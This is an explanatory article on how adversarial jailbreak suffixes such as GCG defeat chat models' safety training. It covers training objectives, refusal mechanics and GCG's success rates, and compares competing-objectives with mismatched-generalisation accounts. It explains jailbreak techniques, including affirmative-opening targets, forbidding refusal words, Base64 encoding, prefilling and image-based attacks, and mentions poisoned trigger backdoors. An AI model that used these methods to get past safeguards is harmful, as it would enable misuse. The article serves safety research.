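# Do adversarial suffixes work by putting language modelling ahead of safety?

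## What an adversarial suffix is and how a chat model comes to refuse

An adversarial suffix is a string of characters that an attacker appends to a request to make a chat model comply instead of refusing. The request stays in plain language, while the suffix is often a run of word fragments, punctuation and bits of code with no evident meaning. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with, say, a weapon or a fraud, and the model usually does so when such a request appears without a suffix. With the right suffix added, the model may answer the same request.

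A jailbreak is any input that gets a model past its safety training. People who write jailbreaks by hand tend to use a pretext or role-play, and a reader can guess why it might work. The text of an adversarial suffix gives no such clue, because a computer search finds it and nobody wrote it to mean anything. Explaining a suffix takes some knowledge of what the search optimises and what a trained refusal consists of.

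### One network, several rounds of training

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it gives high probability to the tokens that follow in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. This goal is called the language-modelling objective. To produce text, the software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The objective does not distinguish good answers from bad ones, so a pretrained model that receives a question may answer it, or may continue with more questions if the text looks like the start of an exam paper.

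Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, started from this gap. Predicting the next token of a webpage, they observed, is a different goal from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". They closed part of the gap in three steps. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to predict those answers. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. In the last step the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity they maximised in that last step was

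$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The term with $\beta$ is a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step. The term with $\gamma$ is the language-modelling objective again, which the team put back because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at some standard language tests. So in InstructGPT the two goals were present in the same formula, pushing on the same weights. (The team also trained a version with $\gamma$ at zero.)

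Training recipes have since changed in detail but kept the same outline. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a current open recipe with three stages: instruction tuning on pairs of prompts and responses, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning with rewards from an automatic checker. *Olmo 3* (2025) follows the same order. Safety training is usually the part of the later data and rewards that favours refusing harmful requests, rather than a separate stage. The safety objective is the goal of that part of the training.

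*OLMo-Detect* describes instruction tuning as using the same next-token loss as pretraining, with answers in place of webpages. When the data include refusals, the model learns to refuse by learning to predict them. Any conflict between language modelling and safety is therefore between tendencies that one set of weights has learned from different data and rewards, not between two separate systems.

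The habits conflict from the start, because being helpful and being harmless require opposite responses when a user asks for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues resolved this by putting helpfulness first in training while asking labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Later developers gave refusal more weight, but they trained it into the same network. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for safe behaviour and could restore 90% of a model's safety performance by intervening on about 5% of its neurons. The neurons that mattered for safety overlapped heavily with those that mattered for helpfulness, so they don't look like a separate module, and the two behaviours needed different patterns of activity in the shared neurons.

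Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer to a harmful request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took harmful answers and compared the probabilities that the safety-trained model and its pretrained original assigned to each token. The two models differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. They give two reasons. People who write example refusals do not write half a harmful answer and then refuse. During reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with "I cannot" also rarely produces the harmful openings that a low score would discourage.

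The rest of a refusal needs little safety training. Qi and colleagues point out that following "I cannot" with something other than help is a normal pattern in language, which a model should have learned in pretraining. Language modelling therefore doesn't always work against safety. It leads a model to keep refusing after "I cannot", just as it leads a model to keep complying after "Sure, here is".

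Not every current model simply complies or refuses. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe this binary choice as OpenAI's traditional design and say it is brittle when a user's intent is unclear. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a method that aims for the most helpful answer within safety limits. The open models in most suffix research, including Llama 2 and Gemma 2, refuse in the older way.

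### The layout of a chat prompt

A conversation with a chat model looks like an exchange of messages. To the network it is one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a programmers' guide from the company that maintains a widely used library of models, makes the point with some emphasis: a chat model is still a language model that continues text. The software joins the messages together and puts fixed markers between them. For a request with a suffix, the parts that matter stand in this order:

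**request → suffix → chat template tokens → answer**

The attacker writes the request and the suffix. The software then adds the chat template tokens, which close the user's turn and, in many models, mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model then writes the answer. Without these tokens, a model may, for example, continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Whoever controls the software can also prefill the answer, which means writing its first words and leaving the model to continue from there.

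*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) stresses that the markers are a weak barrier. Only the markers distinguish a developer's instructions from a user's request or the contents of an email, because the architecture has no separate channel for each.

Template tokens play a special part in refusal because of their position. Chat models process text from left to right, and the computation at each token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The template tokens come after the whole request and suffix, immediately before the first word of the answer. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared the network's internal state at the last token of the instruction with its state at the last token of the template. States at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the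 request was harmful, while those at the end of the template grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. According to their post of the same title on the forum LessWrong, they looked there because removing the template tokens after a harmful instruction makes refusals much rarer. They infer that refusal forms at those tokens "in some cases".

### Residual stream, attention heads and activation patching

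Chat models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. At each token the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which begins as a representation of the token alone. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. For token $j$ at layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling,

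$$X_j^{(\ell)} = X_j^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(X_j^{(\ell-1)}\big) + Y_j^{(\ell)}$$

where the MLP is a block that works on one token at a time and $Y_j^{(\ell)}$ is what attention brings in from the token itself and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the vector at the final token determines the probabilities for the next one. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each part put into it, or take one part out and rerun the model. A property of the text may also correspond to a direction in the space of these vectors, and the refusal direction, whose strength controls whether the model refuses, is the one that matters most for suffixes.

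Attention is the only route by which information passes from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads that work side by side. For a given token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one, multiplies each of their vectors by a fixed matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream:

$$h(x)_j = \sum_{i \le j} A_{j,i}\, W_O W_V\, x_i$$

The weights $A_{j,i}$ sum to one across the tokens that the head can draw on, so a head cannot put the weight it gives the suffix on the request. A suffix could in principle change the answer through what it adds to the template tokens, or by reducing what the harmful request adds to them.

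Activation patching is the standard experiment for finding out which of these parts cause a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. If it does, that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The experiment does not detect components that carry only information the two prompts share, such as the language and the form of the sentence.

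For suffixes, the natural pair is one harmful request with a suffix that works and with a string that does not. Suppose a researcher copies activations from the successful run into the failed one and the model now complies. Those activations were then sufficient for the jailbreak. Copying from the failed run into the successful one tests whether they were necessary, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. If an effect needs two components together, restoring either one alone achieves nothing, while damaging either one destroys the effect. If either component would do, damaging one alone changes nothing. A suffix that acts by two routes might need both of them or might succeed by either, so the choice of experiment can decide what a researcher finds. The details of method matter too: *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, in the words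 of its conclusion, found that *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023)

's own variations of metric and method could lead to different interpretations.

### What the search optimises

The method that made suffixes famous is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. It needs a target, a short piece of text with which the attacker would like the answer to begin. The target affirms the request and restates it: "Sure, here is", followed by a description of whatever the user asked for. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the whole prompt, suffix and template tokens included, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ for the $H$ tokens of the target. The loss is the negative log probability that the model opens its answer with exactly those tokens:

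$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\big(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\big) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\big(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1}\big)$$

A search that uses the model's gradients to pick out promising token swaps changes the suffix step by step to lower this loss.

The loss covers none of the harmful content. Zou and colleagues considered targeting a complete harmful answer but gave two reasons against it. A request has many acceptable answers, and the model may be unlikely to produce the one the attacker writes down. A full answer also ties the suffix to a single request, and they wanted one suffix that would work for many. They also argued against targeting only the word "Sure", because a suffix might achieve that by changing the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke. Restating the request in the target keeps the model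 on topic.

The attack assumes that a model which has begun to comply will continue. Zou and colleagues wrote that targeting the start of the answer "switches the model into a kind of 'mode'" in which the objectionable content follows. They offered this as an intuition with some precedent in earlier jailbreaks, and did not look inside the network for such a mode. Qi and colleagues give a more specific interpretation, which is that an affirmative opening takes the model past the first few tokens, where safety training changed it most.

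Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, collected GCG suffixes that produced the affirmative opening but still failed, because the model promised help and then refused. A low loss therefore does not guarantee a successful jailbreak, and a theory of suffixes has to account for the successful jailbreaks.

### The results of 2023

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under the attack. This rate depends on how the answers are judged. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request, which could require human judgement to decide. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether each output was harmful. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a classifier that grades answers from 0 to 1 and counted 0.65 or more as a success. Because these methods differ,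 comparing percentages across the papers is risky.

GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 harmful behaviours with Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, when it optimised a separate suffix for each behaviour. It succeeded on 56 with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zou and colleagues then optimised a single suffix on 25 behaviours at once and tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2, so a suffix's effect need not depend on the particular request.

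The finding that drew most attention was transfer. Suffixes from small open models also worked on commercial systems whose weights the team had never seen. The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% on Claude. Its detailed results separate the models:

| Success rate over 388 behaviours | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
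| Request plus "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| At least one of several GCG suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

The success rates in the last row are inflated because they allow several tries per request. The best single short suffix reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. The middle row is more useful for explaining how suffixes work. Asking for the affirmative opening in plain words did little, so a suffix must do something that an ordinary instruction to say "Sure" does not.

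Zou and colleagues offered only tentative explanations for why the rates differed so much. Vicuna's training data came from ChatGPT conversations, which may have made suffixes from Vicuna unusually well suited to GPT-3.5. Claude's chat interface seemed to have a filter in front of the model. The rates are also from 2023, and Zou and colleagues expected some of the published strings to stop working after they had warned the companies. When Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG in 2026 to a related attack, which hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, strings from small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. But *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study of 32 models and eight commercial systems, still counts gradient-based search among the main ways to elicit unsafe behaviour.

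### The question in exact form

None of these success rates reveals how a suffix works, and the loss explains why. Before a model outputs probabilities it computes a score for every possible next token, and the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their scores. Take the first word of the answer, and let $a$ be the score of "Sure" and $r$ the score of the word that would open a refusal. Then

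$$\log \frac{p(\text{Sure})}{p(\text{refusal})} = a - r$$

With the other scores fixed, raising $a$ or lowering $r$ makes "Sure" more probable. The search favours either change as long as the loss falls.

The same ambiguity applies to the computation earlier in the network, some of which favours a compliant continuation of the text and some of which favours a refusal. The competing-objectives hypothesis holds that jailbreaks set language modelling or instruction following against safety. On this hypothesis, a suffix could make the model comply by strengthening the computation that favours continuing, weakening the computation that favours refusing, or both. Only measurements and interventions inside the model can distinguish these possibilities.

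## The theoretical case that language modelling and safety compete

Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed the competing-objectives hypothesis in July 2023, a few weeks before GCG appeared, to explain jailbreaks that people write by hand. Under this hypothesis, such a prompt forces the model to choose between an answer that safety training restricts and one that pretraining or instruction following heavily penalises.

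One of their examples asks the model to open its answer with an agreeable phrase that is harmless in itself. Leaving the phrase out would be bad instruction following. Once the model has written it, a refusal would be an odd continuation, because writers who announce an answer usually give one. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes another of the examples, in which the prompt forbids the usual words of refusal. Following that instruction makes those words less likely, and once the answer has begun with something else, language modelling leads the model to continue it.

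In both handwritten examples, an instruction starts the answer and language modelling continues it. An adversarial suffix often contains no instruction that a reader could recognise, so for the hypothesis to cover suffixes, language modelling probably has to start the answer too. The handwritten examples don't support that stronger claim.

Later summaries tend to lose this distinction. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a competition between being helpful and being harmless, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes one between "be helpful" and "be safe". Both illustrate it with harmful requests that claim an educational purpose. This account fits a pretext, which gives the model a reason to help, much better than it fits a string of punctuation and word fragments.

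### The argument from the training formula

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt thought that the conflict comes from the training objective, and that bigger models or more data would not remove it. They pointed to the drift penalty and the pretraining term in the InstructGPT formula. Safety training under such a formula always trades some safety against language modelling, so a prompt may produce a response that puts language modelling ahead of safety. They suggested that a full solution might have to bring human values into pretraining.

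Ouyang and colleagues measured the penalty as divergence from the model already trained on example answers. Describing it as divergence from the base model, meaning the model that comes out of pretraining, is therefore incorrect. The penalty keeps the final model close to one that already follows instructions and may have learned some refusals, so it preserves the habits of pretraining only as far as that intermediate model still has them.

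How much a model gives up for the sake of staying close is a matter of arithmetic. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper behind the now common method of training on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, start from the objective without the pretraining term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

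Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model that it should stay near, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, as before. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that $\pi$ gives, and it is zero only when the two models agree. For a fixed prompt, the whole objective equals

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

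where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$ and a divergence cannot fall below zero, the best possible model is $\pi^{*}$. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward.

Now compare a complying answer $c$ with a refusal $f$. Dividing one probability by the other removes $Z(x)$, and taking logarithms gives

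$$\log\frac{\pi^{*}(c\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(f\mid x)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f\mid x)}}_{\text{base term}} + \underbrace{\frac{r(x,c)-r(x,f)}{\beta}}_{\text{reward term}}$$

So the log-odds of complying equal the log-odds in the reference model plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. For a harmful request the gap should be negative, because training rewards refusal more. The equation is exact for two particular answers. It also holds for complying and refusing in general if we replace each reward with $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, an average over the reference model's answers of that kind that gives more weight to those with higher rewards.

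### One behaviour from two causes

Suppose the model can only comply or refuse. The reference model's odds are 4 to 1 in favour of complying, the reward gap is $-0.5$, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The base term is $\log 4$, about 1.39, and the reward term is $-0.5/0.1 = -5$. The log-odds of complying are their sum, $-3.61$, so the trained model complies about 3% of the time. An attacker then adds a suffix.

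| | Reference odds of complying | Reward gap | Base term | Reward term | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 4 to 1 | −0.5 | 1.39 | −5.0 | 3% |
| Suffix raises the reference odds | 1000 to 1 | −0.5 | 6.91 | −5.0 | 87% |
| Suffix shrinks the reward gap | 4 to 1 | −0.05 | 1.39 | −0.5 | 71% |
| Suffix does some of each | 40 to 1 | −0.25 | 3.69 | −2.5 | 77% |

Anyone who saw only the answers would count all three suffixes as successful jailbreaks. Only the one that raises the reference odds works by putting language modelling, or more exactly the reference model's habits, ahead of safety. It leaves the safety reward unchanged, but the reference model's higher odds of complying outweigh that reward. With the suffix that shrinks the gap, the reference model's odds of complying are still a modest 4 to 1, and safety training contributes only a tenth of what it did.

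The parameter $\beta$ separates these cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains in its chapter on this kind of training that a large $\beta$ ties the model strongly to its reference, while a small one lets the reward dominate. If $\beta$ is halved to 0.05 and the rewards stay the same, the suffix that raises the reference odds to 1000 to 1 produces compliance about 4% of the time, down from 87%. The suffix that shrinks the gap still produces it about 60% of the time. The argument from the training formula can therefore be tested. If suffixes work through the base term, a weaker tie to the reference model should make them less effective, at least until an attacker runs the search again.

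No positive $\beta$ brings the probability of complying to zero, because the reference model's probability is multiplied by the exponential of a finite reward, which is never zero. Some theorists have built on this remaining probability. The survey by Shayegani and colleagues reports a proof by Wolf and colleagues that, under their assumptions, some prompt will bring out any bad behaviour that keeps even a slight probability. *Mission Impossible* (2024), which also proposes a modified RLHF objective, derives a lower bound on the probability of a jailbreak. These results are reasons to expect that jailbreaks exist, but they don't show which of the two terms a particular suffix changes.

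### Mismatched generalisation

Mismatched generalisation, the other failure mode that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt describe, could explain why a string of characters would shrink the reward gap. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model can respond competently to inputs on which it never learned to refuse.

Their best-known case is Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. According to the survey by Shayegani and colleagues, harmful requests in Base64 failed on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which could not read them, but worked on GPT-4, which could. The more capable model was more vulnerable because its safety training had not kept up with what it could understand. This explanation doesn't require language modelling to overpower a refusal, since the model may have hardly any tendency to refuse an encoded request.

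The same survey applies the idea to GCG, on the grounds that safety training data contained nothing like these machine-made prompts. But the analogy with Base64 is loose, because encoding hides the harmful words, while an adversarial suffix leaves the request in plain language, where safety training is strongest. The hypothesis covers suffixes only if the learned refusal fails on the combination of a familiar request and the unfamiliar string that follows it. The string's strangeness can't be enough to cause this, because then any odd string would work and GCG wouldn't need to search for one.

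*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined models that other researchers had deliberately poisoned in training, so that a secret trigger at the end of a prompt made each model behave harmfully. The paper estimated how often each model's learned reward ranked the harmful answer above the harmless one. This happened on about 20% of prompts with no trigger, about 40% with another model's trigger, and nearly 99% with the model's own. So a string the model had not been trained on also made the harmful ranking more common, though much less than the model's own trigger did. An ordinary chat model has no planted trigger, so these figures bear on GCG only by analogy.

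*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* looks for mismatched generalisation in another way, by combining attack techniques that a model resists one at a time. Success with a combination would fit mismatched generalisation and competing objectives equally well. In the worked example, the log-odds of complying start at $-3.61$. If two techniques each add 2 to the base term, either one alone raises the probability of compliance to about 17%, and both together raise it to about 60%, with no change in what safety training contributes.

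### Measuring the reward term

The equation is hard to apply to a real suffix because it describes the best possible model. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in the classic recipe, only approximates that optimum. The approximation may be worst on adversarial suffixes, because safety training seldom includes anything like a GCG suffix and so does little to make the network behave optimally on one. The chat model might therefore comply even when a separate reward model would score the refusal higher.

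Rafailov and colleagues offer a way around this. Their equation can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the two models. Up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, the reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This implicit reward measures how much more likely an answer is under the finished model than under the reference model. If the reward term uses implicit rewards, the decomposition holds by definition for any two models, however well or badly training went. A researcher can then add a suffix, compute both terms and see which one changed, although this doesn't show what computation inside the network caused the change.

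Xie and colleagues computed part of this, using the implicit reward gap with the sign reversed and without the factor $\beta$. A positive value means training still favours the harmless answer. Harmful requests without a suffix had clearly positive values. With suffixes, the values fell to around zero on most models, and nearly half the prompts fell below zero. Llama-2-7B-Chat was the exception. Its values stayed positive on every prompt, and it was also by far the hardest model to jailbreak.

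Taken at face value, this suggests that the suffixes weaken the safety contribution rather than strengthen the language-modelling one. But the search that produced these suffixes was designed to shrink this gap, so its shrinking is expected. Suffixes from GCG, which only tries to make the agreeable opening likely, might behave differently. Xie and colleagues also used Llama-2-7B as the reference for all their open models, including Mistral, which a different company had pretrained. For Mistral, the ratio therefore mixes the effects of safety training with every other difference between the two models.

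On Vicuna-13B, Xie and colleagues pooled suffixes from their own search with suffixes from an earlier method and tested which measure best predicted a jailbreak. A reward gap that favoured the harmful answer almost always meant success, whereas many suffixes with a loss below 0.3 on the target opening failed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the gap scored 0.97 and the target loss 0.82. So making the opening likely is not always enough for a jailbreak, as Ben-Tov and colleagues' failed suffixes also suggest. But the gap includes the chat model's own probability of refusing, which the target loss leaves out, and that alone might explain the gap's better score. Comparing the gap with the chat model's plain log-odds of complying would show whether it does.

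### Where "context contamination" comes from

Explanations of suffixes also often use the phrase "context contamination". *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) used it for something that happened after a jailbreak. Once a model had given one harmful answer, the paper found, it tended to go on answering harmful questions that came as text alone. The initial jailbreak targeted models that accept images as well as text. It paired a bland question with an innocent-looking image that the model's image encoder represented much as it would a harmful picture. The most effective kind of image succeeded 87% of the time on LLaVA and 63% of the time on LLaMA-Adapter V2. The paper's 6,400 scored queries tested this initial jailbreak, while sample conversations illustrated the context contamination.

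In this sense, the contaminant is the model's own earlier answer. That fits language modelling well, because text that already contains harmful help is likely to contain more of it. But the meaning changes even within the paper. A few paragraphs later, the contaminant is the image itself, which contaminates the context before the model has answered anything.

The survey, which shares these three authors, uses "context contamination" much more broadly, for a whole class of attacks that prepare the context so that unwanted output becomes more likely later. The class includes prompts with a fake message in which the model seems to have already agreed, and requests for an affirmative opening. The survey also applies the phrase to GCG, on the grounds that "This prefix contaminates the context" and so puts the language-modelling objective ahead of the safety objective. The string that GCG finds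 is a suffix, so "this prefix" might be a slip for the suffix, or it might mean the affirmative opening that the suffix produces. If it means the opening, the claim is close to the original one, but if it means the suffix, the claim is that gibberish can have the same effect as a harmful answer, and the survey cites no measurement of that.

Other studies of contaminated contexts use meaningful text. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) gave two image-and-text models the beginnings of sentences with known toxicity scores and found that the more toxic beginnings led to harmful output more often. It attributes this to the models' natural tendency to continue their input. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026) found that examples placed in a prompt could shift a model's later output. More capable models were more susceptible, which the paper attributes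 to their richer cultural associations. Most adversarial suffixes differ from the text in these studies because they have no visible theme for a model to continue.

### Before and after the first word

Much of the disagreement becomes clearer if the answer is split at its opening. Write $x$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $o$ for an affirmative opening. The probability of a harmful answer that begins in this way is

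$$p(\text{harmful answer} \mid x, s) = p(o \mid x, s)\;\times\; p(\text{harmful remainder} \mid x, s, o)$$

Language modelling has a clear role in the second factor. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, call the relevant tendency autoregressive consistency. In their idealised definition, for any margin $\epsilon$ there is a point in a text after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. They tested a softer version on 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful answer. With Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both without safety training, the probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions and then levelled off, for both refusals and harmful answers.

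Lyu and colleagues use this to explain why safety training changes mainly the first tokens. The gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, depends on the gap between the model's prediction and the training target. If the base model is already nearly certain how a refusal continues after "I cannot", the later tokens produce almost no gradient. Their theorem shows that the sensitivity of late predictions to the weights is at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the network. When $\epsilon$ is small, safety training leaves the later part of an answer, even a harmful one, almost as it was after pretraining.

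The mechanism is plausible, but the theorem's proof is idealised and the measurements fit the theorem only loosely. Lyu and colleagues describe probabilities of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended prose, where many wordings would do. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound becomes $C$, which rules out nothing. However, an average of 0.5 could come from many near-certain tokens and a few open choices, and then the argument would apply to the near-certain ones.

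Not every model has the shallow pattern. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that they differ greatly from the base model throughout their answers to safety prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a conversation before it decides, and finds that the effect of safety training is spread over the assessment and is greatest near the decision. An agreeable first phrase should matter less in such models, because safety training still influences the text that follows.

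The first factor, which concerns the answer's first word, is harder to explain. When the model produces that word, the context contains a plainly worded harmful request, a garbled string and the chat template tokens. Pretraining offers no obvious reason why such text should lead to "Sure" more readily than to "I cannot". Momentum is a persuasive explanation for the rest of the answer, but it doesn't explain the first word, because the context doesn't yet contain any agreement or partial answer to continue.

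The oddness of adversarial suffixes is not evidence for or against the language modelling explanation. The base term depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of complying and refusing, and a garbled string might raise that ratio through an association that readers wouldn't notice. A run of formatting symbols, for example, could resemble the top of a technical page, where instructions usually follow. According to the survey by Shayegani and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues searched in 2019 for tokens that steer base models such as GPT-2, which had no safety training to defeat. Searches can evidently find strings that work through language modelling alone, but whether GCG suffixes do so in chat models has to be measured.

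### Does a trained model have objectives at all?

One objection to the phrase "competing objectives" is that an objective is a formula developers use during training. When the model answers a user, its fixed weights turn tokens into probabilities; no formula is being maximised and no reward is given. It is therefore unclear how a suffix could make the model put one objective ahead of another.

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the objection some theoretical support. They argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for understanding this kind of training. In their account, the original language model is a prior, meaning the probabilities held before seeing evidence. The reward is the evidence, and training approximates the posterior, which combines the two. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) develops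 the same account with the formula for $\pi^{*}$ given above. The result is a single distribution over answers, within which language modelling and safety do not compete.

The objection is right about the wording, but the hypothesis can be restated without assuming that the model has goals at run time. The decomposition is the Bayesian rule that posterior log-odds equal prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. Saying that a suffix puts language modelling ahead of safety can then mean that it raises the prior's contribution while the weight of the evidence stays the same, and both quantities can be measured.

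The objection does defeat a looser use of the words. If "prioritising language modelling" just means that the model continued the text when it should have refused, the phrase explains nothing, because every answer is a continuation of text and so every jailbreak qualifies. The survey's remark about GCG comes close to this looser use, since the survey names no observation that would count against it. The mechanistic versions of the hypothesis can be tested, because they hold that particular parts of the network favour continuing and others favour refusing, and a researcher can measure or remove those parts. The decomposition alone doesn't guarantee that such parts exist, since one set of neurons could produce both terms. The overlap Chen and colleagues found between safety and helpfulness neurons suggests that the separation may not be clean.

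### What each account predicts

The accounts imply different results for several practical tests. The table compares a suffix that acts only by strengthening language modelling with one that acts only by weakening refusal. The second is what we would expect from mismatched generalisation.

| Test | If the suffix strengthens language modelling | If the suffix weakens refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same prompt and suffix to the reference model | Its odds of complying rise too | Its odds of complying barely change |
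| Measure the refusal signal just before the first word | It is about normal, but something outweighs it | It is weaker than normal |
| Restore the refusal signal to its level without the suffix | Little changes | Refusals return |
| Remove the parts of the network that favour continuing | The suffix loses most of its effect | The suffix keeps its effect, though compliance may fall overall |
| Use the suffix where there is no refusal to overcome | It still makes the affirmative opening likelier | It has little effect on the opening |
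| Retrain with a smaller $\beta$ and the same rewards | The suffix loses much of its force | The suffix loses less |

Restoring the refusal signal is a fair test only if the researcher returns it to its normal level and no further, because a strong enough push towards refusal should defeat either kind of suffix. A normal refusal signal is not decisive evidence for language modelling, because the suffix might stop later layers from acting on the signal, which would weaken refusal without changing the measurement. A suffix can also use both routes, as in the last row of the worked example, so experiments should measure how much each contributes.

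A suffix's success on a large model does little to distinguish competing objectives from mismatched generalisation, because both failure modes predict it. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt expected competing objectives to persist in larger models because the training formula stays the same. They also expected mismatched generalisation to persist, or get worse, because capabilities outgrow safety data.

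Under context contamination in its original sense, a suffix matters only because it produces the affirmative opening. Prefilling the same opening without the suffix should then lead to a full harmful answer just as often. If the model returns to a refusal more often after the prefilled opening, the suffix must still affect the answer after the first words.

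## Experiments that change the prompt or the first words of the answer

In the simplest experiments on jailbreaks, a researcher changes one thing in the prompt or writes the first words of the answer, then counts how often the model complies. The researcher doesn't examine or alter the model's internals. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) was limited to such experiments because it studied commercial models whose weights were not public.

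### Agreeable openings and forbidden refusals

Their main test set had 32 harmful requests. Half came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and they adapted the rest from Anthropic's records of attempts to make its models misbehave. They set each model to pick the most likely token at each step and labelled the answers by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was harmful and addressed the request, even if the information in it was poor.

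Two of the jailbreaks had controls. One prompt told the model to begin with an agreeable phrase, and its control told the model to begin with "Hello!" instead. The other prompt forbade the usual words of refusal, and its control reversed the rules to encourage the model to apologise.

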